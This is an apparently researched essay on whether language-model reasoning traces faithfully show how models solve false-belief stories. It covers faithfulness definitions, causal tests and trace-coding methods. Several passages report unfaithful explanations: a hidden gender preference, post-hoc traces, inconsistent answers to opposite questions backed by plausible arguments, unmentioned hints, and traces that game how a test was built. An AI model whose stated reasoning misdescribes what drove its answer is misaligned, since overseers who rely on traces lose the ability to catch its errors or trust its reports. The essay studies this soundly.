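# Whether Reasoning Traces Show How Language Models Take Perspectives and Select Facts

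## False-belief stories, reasoning traces and what "faithful" means

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in good answers. The trace reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people use it as one when they check for mistakes or watch for signs of bad behaviour. They disagree, however, about whether it really is such a record.

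Much of that dispute has concerned arithmetic, logic and multiple-choice questions. Stories about what people know offer another test because they require theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and wishes to others and to predict behaviour from them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that traces on such stories often contain a recognisable strategy, in which the model lists the facts, drops those that a character could not know, and reasons from the rest.

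### The false-belief task

In a false-belief task, a character's belief differs from reality, and the question is what the character thinks or will do. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 to study young children. A short version has five facts:

- **F1.** Mara puts the key in the drawer.
- **F2.** Mara leaves the room.
- **F3.** Tom moves the key to an opaque jar.
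- **F4.** Tom waters a plant.
- **F5.** Mara returns.

Mara will look for the key in the drawer, because Tom moved it to the jar while she was away and she cannot see through the jar when she comes back.

The belief has to be false to distinguish a reader who thinks about Mara's mind from one who thinks only about where the key is. If Tom had left the key alone, both would correctly answer "drawer", but once he moves it, their answers differ. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. But a right answer takes more than theory of mind. Bloom and German point out that a child must also follow two characters, remember both the old place and the new one, and understand that the question is where the character *will* look, not where she should.

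Perspective-taking means working out what Mara knows or believes and answering from that position. Fact filtering means selecting the facts that bear on the question, here the ones Mara could know. The filter keeps F1, F2 and F5. It drops F3, which happened while Mara was out of the room, and F4, which she also missed and which is unrelated to the key. In the remaining story the key is in the drawer, so the question about Mara's belief becomes a question about where the key is. Some prompts make a model filter the facts as a separate step.

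The two strategies usually go together, but a model could use one without the other. It could keep a running note of where Mara last saw the key and never select facts. It could also select facts by the wrong standard. For example, a model that kept every fact about the key would drop F4, keep F3 and answer "jar".

### Orders of belief

"The key is in the jar" is a claim about the world, and psychologists call reasoning at this level zero-order. "Mara thinks the key is in the drawer" is a first-order belief attribution. "Tom thinks that Mara thinks the key is in the drawer" is a second-order attribution, because it attributes to Tom a belief about Mara's belief.

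Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, describe how to turn a first-order story into a second-order one with two additions. First, Mara passes the window and sees Tom move the key, but Tom does not notice her. Second, the child is asked where Tom thinks Mara will look. The right answer is "drawer". If a child answers "jar", the reason for the error is unclear, since the jar is both where the key is (zero-order) and where Mara will look (first-order). The modified story that Arslan and colleagues used adds another move to separate these errors. In Mara's story, someone else would move the key from the jar to a shelf while both Mara and Tom were away, so "shelf" would be a zero-order answer and "jar" a first-order one. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65% fitted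 first-order reasoning and 29% zero-order.

Several strategies can lead to the same answer, so an experimenter testing children has to write a story in which those strategies give different answers. A reasoning model seems to offer a quicker way to tell them apart, because its trace apparently shows which strategy it used.

### Traces and summaries

The reasoning text shown to readers is often a summary of the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, puts the length of the hidden reasoning at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI does not release this text from the models it hosts, but it offers a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw trace and that a different model writes the summary. On the newer Claude models, the summary is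 also hidden unless the developer asks for it. Models with downloadable weights can show the full trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those who host its open-weight model can return it.

The Claude model that does the thinking never receives the summary, so the summary cannot have produced the answer. If the summary contains the sentence "Mara did not see the move", that is indirect evidence about the trace, and the trace is in turn evidence about the model. An investigator also cannot learn anything by rewriting the summary, because when a developer sends a hidden block of thinking back to Anthropic, the server rebuilds the original from an encrypted copy and ignores any text the developer has put in the empty field.

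### Faithfulness and its parts

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace describes the process that produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require a faithful explanation to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine. The explanation can be idealised and doesn't have to put every internal computation into words.

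In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to report what the photograph shows. No one in the task has a false belief, yet Bloom and German note that three-year-olds fail it just as they fail the false-belief task. Language models may also treat the two tasks alike. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, that track whether a representation no longer matches the world. The same signature appeared with photographs and with tasks that use no natural language. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model also runs computations specific to belief.

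Suppose a model solves Mara's story by this general mechanism and its trace contains "Mara did not see the move". The sentence can still be faithful by the standard of Barez and colleagues, as long as the mechanism's output depends on what Mara saw. If the output would be the same whatever she saw, the sentence gives a false account of how the model reached its answer, even if it is true of Mara.

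Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, divide faithfulness into soundness and completeness. An explanation is **sound** if every concept it cites as an influence on the answer has a causal effect on the answer. It is **complete** if it cites as an influence every concept in the question that has such an effect. A concept that has an effect but isn't cited as an influence is a **hidden concept**.

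Their example of a hidden concept comes from earlier work by Katie Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two nurses was better qualified, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When only the genders were swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80% of trials and never cited gender. Reading the explanations one by one would not have revealed the preference for women, because each gave sensible reasons for choosing that candidate.

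Barez and colleagues use "soundness" differently, to mean that reasoning meets the norms of logic or law. A model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately, so Luo and colleagues' definition is the useful one for questions about causes.

A trace for Mara's story might read: "Mara put the key in the drawer, she left, and she did not see Tom move it, so she will look in the drawer." This trace credits F1 and F2. It also mentions F3, but only to rule it out of Mara's knowledge, so a mention is not always a credit. If F1 is changed so that Mara puts the key on a shelf, the answer should become "shelf". If she stays and watches, it should become "jar". If Tom never touches the key, the answer should remain "drawer", which fits the trace's treatment of F3. Yet F2 matters only because of F3, since Mara's absence would make no difference if nobody had moved the key. Testing facts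 one at a time can miss this joint effect. F5 is a minor problem for the strict definition, because a trace may well cite Mara's return even though deleting it would hardly change the answer. Judgments of faithfulness should therefore not depend on F5.

Suppose a model picks whichever container the story names first. It answers "drawer", and would have given the same answer if Mara had been there watching Tom. If its trace explains the answer by her absence, the trace is unsound, because her absence had no effect on the answer. The trace is also incomplete, because it doesn't mention the order of the containers, which did affect the answer.

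Soundness and completeness, as defined here, concern the facts in the story and don't measure whether the written trace affected the answer. **Causal dependence** means that the answer changes when someone changes the content of the trace and holds all else fixed. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this property necessity and discuss it alongside two others. In what follows, *P* is the prompt, *C* is the trace and *A* is the answer.

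- *Sufficiency*: the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one knows the trace, *H*(*A* | *C*), is low.
- *Completeness*: once one knows the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: *A* depends causally on *C*.

A trace that ends "so she will look in the drawer" is almost always sufficient for the answer because it states it, but the model may still have taken the answer directly from the story. Jia and colleagues stress that testing whether the trace was necessary requires intervening on it, not just reading it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from small synthetic experiments. Even when every step matches the correct chain, observation cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact.

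### Three causal structures

When a model produces a good trace and a right answer, the two could be related in three ways. The answer may depend on the story only through the trace, with the model working out in writing that Mara missed the move and using that to answer "drawer". The story may instead produce the trace and the answer separately, so that the model settles on "drawer" while reading and the trace has no effect on the answer. Or the answer may depend both on the trace and directly on the story.

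Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call these the causal chain, the common cause and the full connection. They also define isolation, in which neither the instruction nor the trace affects the answer, but set it aside. They describe a model in the causal chain as reasoning and one in the common-cause structure as explaining. To identify the structure, they damage the trace while keeping the instruction, then bias the instruction while keeping the trace, and measure accuracy each time. The effect of the trace is *E*(*Y* | *Z*, do(*X*)) − *E*(*Y* | *Z*), where *Y* is the score on the answer, *Z* is the instruction, *X* is the trace, and do(*X*) means the experimenter has set the trace.

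The same model can show different causal structures on different tasks. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, report that GPT-4 showed the common-cause pattern on addition problems. Randomising its written steps lowered its accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, while a misleading remark in the instruction lowered it to 82.6%. On multiplication, randomising the steps cut accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, and the misleading remark did not reduce it. This is probably because GPT-4 could add without writing out the steps but could not multiply that way. If so, we should expect the trace to have no effect on the answer to a five-fact story about a key, which a capable model may solve without written steps.

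GPT-4 is not a reasoning model, but DeepSeek-R1 is. Fu and colleagues separated DeepSeek-R1's long thinking passage from the steps it then sets out in its reply. Randomising the steps lowered accuracy on multiplication from 99.0% to 65.2%, while randomising only the thinking left it at 98.8%. The thinking may still have been useful, because the steps stayed fixed and may already have contained whatever the thinking had found. The labels are also coarser than they look, because they rest on tests of statistical significance. Fu and colleagues think the real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

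Better scores with a trace than without one do not identify the structure either. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that the gain could come from the visible text, from the extra computation, or from internal activity that the text helps to organise.

The structure can also change partway through a trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point at which nine open-weight models internally settled on an answer with the point at which the answer appeared in the text. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing after it had settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls such later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they have little effect on the final answer. The sentence "Mara did not see the move" might therefore affect the answer in the second line of a trace but not in the twentieth, which is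 a reason to examine particular sentences as well as whole traces.

### When description and causation come apart

A model might internally track what Mara saw as it reads the story, arrive at "drawer", and then write a trace that sets out this reasoning. If we replace the trace with one in which Mara watches Tom through the door and the model still answers "drawer", then the original trace did not cause the answer, even though it described the model's reasoning accurately.

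Definitions of faithfulness disagree about this trace. It passes by those of Luo and colleagues, since F1 and F2 affect the answer and nothing unmentioned does. Barez and colleagues would fail it because they require the steps to be causally relevant, and here a step can be negated without changing the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model has fixed its answer before the trace begins, notes an awkward consequence. If a model receives a trace with a planted mistake and still answers correctly, its reasoning counts as unfaithful, even though it is perhaps doing what its users would prefer. It seems better to use separate terms for whether a trace correctly describes what affects the answer and whether its steps themselves affect the answer. A correct description is of some use even if the steps have no effect, but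 anyone who hopes to catch a model's errors by watching its trace needs to know whether they do.

The opposite case, in which the answer depends on the trace but the trace omits something that shaped it, is more troubling. Suppose the prompt ends with the user's remark "I'd guess the drawer." The remark leads the model to write a trace about Mara's absence, and the model then takes its answer from that trace. Editing the trace changes the answer, so causal dependence holds. But without the remark the model would have written a different trace and answered "jar", and the trace never mentions the remark. Completeness in the information-theoretic sense of Jia and colleagues does not detect this omission. If the trace fixes the answer, the prompt adds no information about the answer once the trace is known, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is near zero even though the remark affected which trace the model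 wrote.

Such unmentioned influences may also occur without a planted remark. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered Yes to both or No to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect a leaning towards Yes or No that does not appear in the traces. They acknowledge that reversing a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, but they also found signs of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began. The low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging, but Arcuschin and colleagues consider consistent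 behaviour necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the internal process.

An investigator is in much the same position with Mara's story. "Mara did not see the move" is true, and a competent reader would write it whether or not that thought led to their answer. If a model's trace contains that sentence and its answer is "drawer", the investigator still needs evidence that the thought produced the answer.

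## Recording perspective-taking and fact selection in a trace

De Haan and colleagues claim that reasoning models, unprompted, list facts and take up a character's viewpoint, and they quote passages of reasoning text alongside test scores. The passages support some parts of the claim better than others, and they show what a more systematic record of a trace would need to include.

### The tests and their scores

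The study covered four reasoning models: GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. Claude was the only one whose thinking the researchers could switch off, so they also ran it without thinking for comparison. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 wherever a model allowed it. An earlier version of the study, de Haan (2025), in *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, carries the date 27 August 2025, so the scores describe models well behind today's. There were four batteries of tests:

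- *Sally-Anne stories* are false-belief tasks built like the story of Mara's key, with three first-order and three second-order stories.
- *Strange Stories* are short scenes in which someone lies, pretends, jokes, tells a white lie, misunderstands, is sarcastic or attempts a double bluff. The model judges whether a remark is true and then explains why the character made it.
- *Imposing Memory* presents longer stories, followed by claims to judge true or false. Some claims concern nested mental states, and others require only memory for the facts.
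- *Modified tasks* are new stories modelled on the small changes with which Tomer Ullman had made GPT-3 fail in 2023. The researchers wrote fresh ones because newer models might have seen Ullman's in training.

After reading a Sally-Anne story, the model answered a question about where the object really was, then one about what a character believed. The instructions asked for accurate, brief answers. Models that showed no reasoning then had to explain why the character held that belief. GPT-5 also had to do this because its reasoning summaries left out most of its reasoning, while Claude's summaries were informative for every prompt the researchers tried. The modified tasks had no general instructions.

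An answer earned 2 points if both the result and the reasoning were correct, 1 point if the reasoning came close, and 0 if the reasoning was incorrect. It also earned 1 point if the model changed its mind when questioned, in either direction, and properly explained why. The researchers then halved the averages, so a perfect score is 1. The last three rows of the table below are plain averages of the scores they published for each category or question.

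| Test | Claude, thinking on | Claude, thinking off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order false belief | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second-order false belief | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Strange Stories | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Imposing Memory | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Modified tasks | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

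Grok-3-mini lost its second-order points on a story where it merged what two characters knew. Thinking made no difference to Claude's average on the Strange Stories, helped a little on Imposing Memory and helped most on the modified tasks. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mainly makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and probably doesn't give them a new form of theory of mind. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the largest gap comes from 14 questions about seven stories and, as they acknowledge, Claude with thinking off is not the model that existed before reasoning training.

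The scores also cannot be used to test faithfulness. When a model displayed its reasoning, the graders treated that text as its explanation, so a sensible trace with a right answer earned full marks whether or not the answer depended on the trace. Otherwise, they graded the model's reply to the follow-up question "why?", which came after the answer and so could not have produced it.

Asking "why?" can also change the answer. In one modified task, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Claude without thinking answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and gave a justification. When the researchers asked why, it switched to toys, noting that Jake had packed the box himself. The switch earned partial credit that the first answer alone would not have received. The researchers did not ask the thinking version this follow-up on these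 tasks, so the two columns for Claude are not quite comparable.

### Reading the excerpts

In one Imposing Memory story, Hannah asks at lunch for a free chair next to Ama, who is saving it for Abi, so Hannah sits with Carolyn. Hannah tells Carolyn that Abi went home sick that morning, and Carolyn replies that Ama was in a rehearsal with her all morning. The model must judge a statement in which Ama claims that she did not save the seat that day, because Abi was sick, and that she told Hannah so. Claude's reasoning summary lists six numbered events, splits the statement into parts and checks each against the story. Its conclusion is that the statement is false, because Ama told Hannah that she *was* saving the seat.

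De Haan and colleagues present this as an example of filtering the facts. The trace clearly lists facts, but the filtering is harder to find. Abi's illness stays on the list even though Ama didn't know about it. The summary does mention Ama's ignorance, but her own words to Hannah are enough to refute the statement. Claude also makes a small slip when it lists that Ama "probably didn't know" about the illness and then drops the "probably" when checking the statement.

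A second excerpt is a better example of perspective-taking. The question is whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. In the story, Hannah complains that Ama thinks Matthias has a crush on Hannah. In its summary, Claude separates what Ama thinks from what Hannah supposes Ama thinks, notes that the crush is Matthias's rather than Hannah's, and answers "No" because nothing in the story suggests that Ama held that belief. De Haan and colleagues compare this to a prompting method by Alex Wilf and colleagues, which first cuts a story down to what a character knows. But here Claude tracks who believes what about whom and does not work out which events Ama saw or missed.

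In a modified task that every model failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room, where the flower is in plain view. Claude lists six events in its summary, reasons "from Adu's perspective" that he doesn't know about the move, calls the story a "classic false belief task" and answers "on the chest". Its list ends with Adu returning from school and omits that he enters the room, where he can see the flower.

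The words "classic false belief task" suggest that Claude may have recognised a familiar type of story and given the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that such a shortcut would not explain the gains on other kinds of task and that the flower story is hard because the reader has to picture the scene. Neither argument is decisive, since a model could use a template for false-belief stories and another method for sarcasm.

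Claude with thinking on got full marks on a story about a shoe box made of see-through cardboard, but that story states that you can see what is inside. In the flower story, the reader has to infer what Adu can see. Adding the sentence "Adu can see the suitcase from the door" would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Do models take perspectives unprompted?

De Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning models seem able to take a character's perspective when needed, without an instruction to do so. The excerpts show that traces can contain text that takes a character's perspective, but not how often, because the study reports no count of traces with and without it. Such text is also not entirely "unprompted", because although no one told Claude to filter the story, a question about what Ama thought Matthias believed already identifies the characters whose beliefs it should consider.

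Models can also fail to take another's perspective when asked to. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a game in which an interceptor tries to break a code without access to the secret keywords. Asked to reason from the interceptor's position, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both wrongly assumed that the interceptor had the keywords. Both models are old now, but the error matters for reading traces because a text can be presented as a character's viewpoint and still include facts that the character doesn't know.

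De Haan and colleagues caution that traces do not always give the real reason for an answer. They cite experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models often did not mention the hints that had influenced their answers. The excerpts are therefore evidence about what models write, and a careful record should make claims only about that.

### A procedure for coding traces

The coder's first job comes before reading any trace. It is to number the facts of the story and mark which ones each character could know when the question arises, whether by seeing, hearing or remembering them. For Mara these are F1, F2 and F5. For Adu they include the flower's new position, which he can see on entering. The coder then splits the trace into sentences and records four things:

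1. **Facts listed.** Which numbered facts appear, and has the wording changed? Facts that the model left out or invented go here too.
2. **Facts excluded, and why.** "Mara did not see Tom move it" excludes F3 because she was absent. A trace that never mentions the plant has not excluded F4, so silence needs a code of its own.
3. **Viewpoint stated.** This may be the world's, Mara's, or Tom's view of Mara's. Whether the facts placed in that viewpoint are ones the character could know is a separate entry.
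4. **First appearance of the answer.** The coder notes the sentence number, the total number of sentences and any later change of answer.

Remarks such as "classic false belief task" deserve a further code, because they may point to a shortcut. Applied to two of Claude's summaries, the scheme gives this:

| | Ama and Matthias | Adu's flower |
|---|---|---|
| Facts listed | Hannah's remarks about Ama | Six events, without Adu entering the room |
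| Facts excluded | None for absence | Lin's move, because Adu was away |
| Viewpoint stated | Hannah's view of Ama, kept apart from Ama's own | Adu's, but without what he can see |
| Answer first appears | At the end | Near the end, after the story type |
| Story type named | No | Yes |

Recording where each answer appears in a longer trace can show that a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it, which the final answer alone would not show. In another modified task, a friend has told Jake that a shoe box contains toys, and the model must judge whether it is true that Jake is delighted to find it. DeepSeek-R1 first wrote, correctly, that this might be false, since Jake believed his friend. It then mistook the statement it was judging for part of the story and gave "True" as its final answer.

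Other researchers have used different units. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), on models that infer young people's mental health from their conversations, also codes traces sentence by sentence. One of its codes marks a return to an earlier line of reasoning, and another marks a guess about someone's feelings that goes beyond the evidence. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) instead gives each whole trace one of four levels:

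- reasoning from surface cues alone
- reasoning about another player's behaviour
- reasoning about that player's mental states
- reasoning about what that player thinks about one's own mental states

A trace receives the highest level it reaches, and whether its reasoning about minds fits the information in the prompt is judged separately. This method is quick and makes models easy to compare. But one sentence about another player's thoughts could raise the level of a trace that otherwise relies on surface cues. The sentence-level record would show when this happens.

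### Blind coding and agreement

Coders should not know which model wrote a trace, whether thinking was on, or whether the answer was right. Most traces end with the answer, so one person can remove it wherever it appears before another codes the rest. Otherwise, a coder who knows that "chest" is wrong can easily notice that Adu's entry into the room is missing, which they might well have overlooked without knowing.

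At least two people should code the same traces independently. Simple percentage agreement can mislead when one code is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 90% of traces as excluding the hidden move. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of traces. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only about 0.44.

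The same effect appears in real data. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators label beliefs drawn from 21 stories. All three agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a belief had a special context, such as deception, but multi-annotator kappa was 0.63 because most beliefs had none. They agreed less often, 85.9% of the time, on who had access to a piece of information, the judgment closest to fact filtering, yet kappa was 0.82. The annotators were checking candidate labels from a language model, which may have raised agreement on everything.

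### Language models as judges

Coding by hand is slow, so many researchers give part of the work to a language model. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* used GPT-5.6 Sol for the initial annotation of 164 traces, and *Beyond Sally-Anne* used Gemini 3.1 Pro, guided by ten examples that its four authors had annotated together.

The choice of judge can change the results considerably. Bawatneh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether beliefs that another model had extracted from a story matched a reference list. GPT-5 agreed with human decisions 87.8% of the time and Llama-3.3 70B 75.9%. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama raised the models' scores by 14 to 19 points out of 100 but barely changed their ranking. Even GPT-5 gave higher scores than people did, averaging 64.5 on outputs that humans scored at 58.2. A change of judge may therefore alter absolute figures, such as the share of traces that filter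 facts, without much effect on comparisons between models.

A judge that knows the right answer brings another risk, which *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers gave models a profile of someone's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, withheld the earlier conversation, and asked which of four continuations fitted the profile. On counselling dialogues, Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 83% of the time and GPT-5 only 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. To compare the two models' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score 50 pairs of traces from 0 to 2 on four dimensions.

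| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute coverage | Refers to at least four of the six parts of the profile | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Elimination specificity | Ties each rejected option to a specific conflict with the profile | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Consistency verification | Checks the chosen option against most or all of the profile | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| Surface or structural language | Argues from consistency with the profile, not similarity of topic | 1.62 | 0.96 |

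The rubric's criteria are concrete, and one of them, elimination specificity, relates closely to which facts a trace excludes and why. The judge did not know which model had written each trace, and the researchers had masked references to the answer options. But the judge saw the correct option and was told to use it only to assess whether the trace's checking was sound. Since Gemini was usually right and GPT-5 usually wrong, any bias towards traces that pointed to the correct option would have favoured Gemini on every dimension.

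The rubric also has no code for reasoning about the test itself. In one trace, Gemini wrote that in datasets of this kind the profile is usually an interpretation of the correct continuation, and then looked for the option that echoed the profile's wording. This may be a good way to find the answer, but it relies on how people build such tests. It needs its own code, as does the phrase "classic false belief task".

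Yadav and colleagues also gave the traces to weaker models. With Gemini's traces, Mistral 24B rose from 6% to 60% correct and Mistral Nemo from 7% to 49%, while GPT-5's traces made little difference. Gemini's traces therefore contained information that another model could use, but this result doesn't show whether Gemini's own answers depended on them.

### Asking for the beliefs separately

An investigator can also ask a model directly for the information a coder looks for in its trace. In *OmniToM*, the model reads a story and fills in a table of who believes what, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. It separately answers the usual questions about the story. The benchmark covers 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs.

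Models were much better at listing facts than at assigning them to characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at the task overall, scored 78 out of 100 on facts about the world and 53 on characters' first-order beliefs. This is a good reason to code listing and exclusion separately, because a model that lists every event may still be unable to work out who knows about them.

Models that wrote good tables did not always answer questions well either. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine models on the tables and last on the questions. In one story, Xiao Gang moves a shirt from a box to a drawer after Zhang Wei has left. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including where Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look (the box). But in its table, Xiao Gang believes that Zhang Wei knows about the move. If the model had taken its answer from that row, it should have chosen the drawer.

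Bawatneh and colleagues warn against treating such a table as a hidden chain of thought or as evidence of what caused an answer, because the model produces the table and the answer separately. When answering, the model may not have made the mistakes in the table or used the beliefs that the table lists correctly. The table is still useful alongside a trace. If a trace omits the fact that Adu can see the flower, asking the model separately what Adu can see would show whether it can work this out.

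### What a summary leaves out

The two excerpts that de Haan and colleagues use to illustrate fact filtering and perspective-taking are summaries of Claude's reasoning. The excerpts from DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, which displayed their reasoning in full, are less tidy. R1's goes back and forth about Jake's delight, and Grok's lists four possible reasons for a father's remark about a clean kitchen. Claude's reasoning may be tidier than theirs, or the summaries may only make it look that way. The published text doesn't show which is true, so the lunch-table facts may appear as a numbered list only because the reasoning was summarized.

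This is a problem for anyone studying Claude or the models that OpenAI hosts, because Anthropic and OpenAI still withhold the raw text. It may also affect the comparison in *DialToM*. Yadav and colleagues accessed GPT-5 through OpenAI's service, so its traces were presumably summaries, and some of the missing checks may have been in text that the judge was not given.

Summarizing a trace affects some codes more than others. A summary may keep the main facts and the viewpoint, but it can easily drop a rejected answer, a moment of doubt or a remark about the type of story. It also changes the length and possibly the order of the text, so where the answer first appears in the summary is weak evidence of where it first appeared in the trace. If a summary does not mention that Mara missed the move, the coder should enter "unknown" rather than "absent".

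Investigators can use models with downloadable weights to estimate what is lost when traces are summarised. They can code the full traces, have another model summarise them, and ask new coders to code the summaries. Comparing the two sets of codes would show which codes remain after summarising, but only for that summariser, since a company's own summariser may keep and drop different things.

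## Choosing stories that separate perspective-taking from shortcuts

A model can produce a right answer and a sensible trace by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a model that always picks the first container in Mara's story would correctly answer "drawer". If its training data contained many explanations of false-belief tests, it could also give the usual explanation in its trace.

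In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about ExploreToM, a set of theory-of-mind stories. Its accuracy there rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but on another set, Hi-ToM, it fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. A model could answer 87% of ExploreToM's questions correctly by naming the story's only or most prominent room when the question asks for a room, and the last container mentioned otherwise. The paper also includes a trace from a model trained on data with such shortcuts, which was asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are. In the trace, the model works out where Jack thinks they are and gives that as its answer, without considering what Emma or Nathan knew.

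An investigator therefore needs stories on which the shortcuts give wrong answers.

### Rival rules for Mara's story

At least four rules besides perspective-taking lead to "drawer":

- *First place*: name the first container in the story.
- *Wrong place*: if the question is what someone thinks or where they will look, name the container that does not hold the key.
- *Famous test*: recognise the Sally-Anne story and give its usual answer, the place where the absent character left the object.
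- *Seeing*: if the character saw everything, or can see the object now, she will go to the right place. Otherwise she will go to the wrong one.

The seeing rule comes from research on children. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, explain that some psychologists think children of about 4 to 6 use this rule, and call it perceptual access reasoning. It is the hardest of the four to spot in a trace, because a model using it could truthfully write that Mara did not see the move. The model would not work out what Mara believes, only that she will be wrong, and with two containers there is only one wrong answer.

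The table shows what each rule predicts when the story or the question changes.

| Version | Perspective-taking | First place | Wrong place | Famous test | Seeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| The story opens by mentioning the jar | drawer | jar | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Tom puts the key back before Mara returns | drawer | drawer | jar | drawer | jar |
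| Mara stays and watches the move | jar | drawer | drawer | drawer | jar |
| Mara watches the move, then leaves and returns | jar | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| The jar is glass, and Mara sees the key as she comes in | jar | drawer | drawer | drawer | jar |
| Tom tells Mara about the move, and she believes him | jar | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Tom tells Mara, but she knows that he always lies | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
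| Original story; where will Tom look? | jar | drawer | drawer | drawer | jar |
| Original story; where is the key? | jar | drawer | jar | jar | jar |

Two versions separate perspective-taking from all four rules: the one in which Mara watches the move before leaving, and the one in which Tom tells her the truth. The right answer in both is "jar", but a model that always names the key's real location would also give that answer, so these versions are useful only alongside stories whose right answer is "drawer".

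The version with the liar is meant to catch a model that assumes a character believes whatever she hears, even though every column has the same answer. Such a model passes when Tom is honest but fails when Mara knows that he lies. The question about the key's location mainly checks that the model has followed the story.

The famous-test column is the least certain because nobody knows how closely a story must resemble the original test before a model gives the stock answer. Published papers also describe versions in which the character watches the move, so a model might have memorised the answer to those too.

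### Ullman's alterations

The best-known use of altered stories is *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, from early 2023. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) changed two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each and measured the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to each possible next word.

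In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly assigned a 99% probability to Sam believing that the bag holds chocolate. In separate versions, Ullman then made the bag transparent, wrote that Sam cannot read, had a trusted friend tell Sam about the popcorn, or had Sam fill the bag and write the label herself. Sam has no reason to think the bag holds chocolate in any of these versions, but GPT-3.5 still assigned that belief a probability between 87% and 98%.

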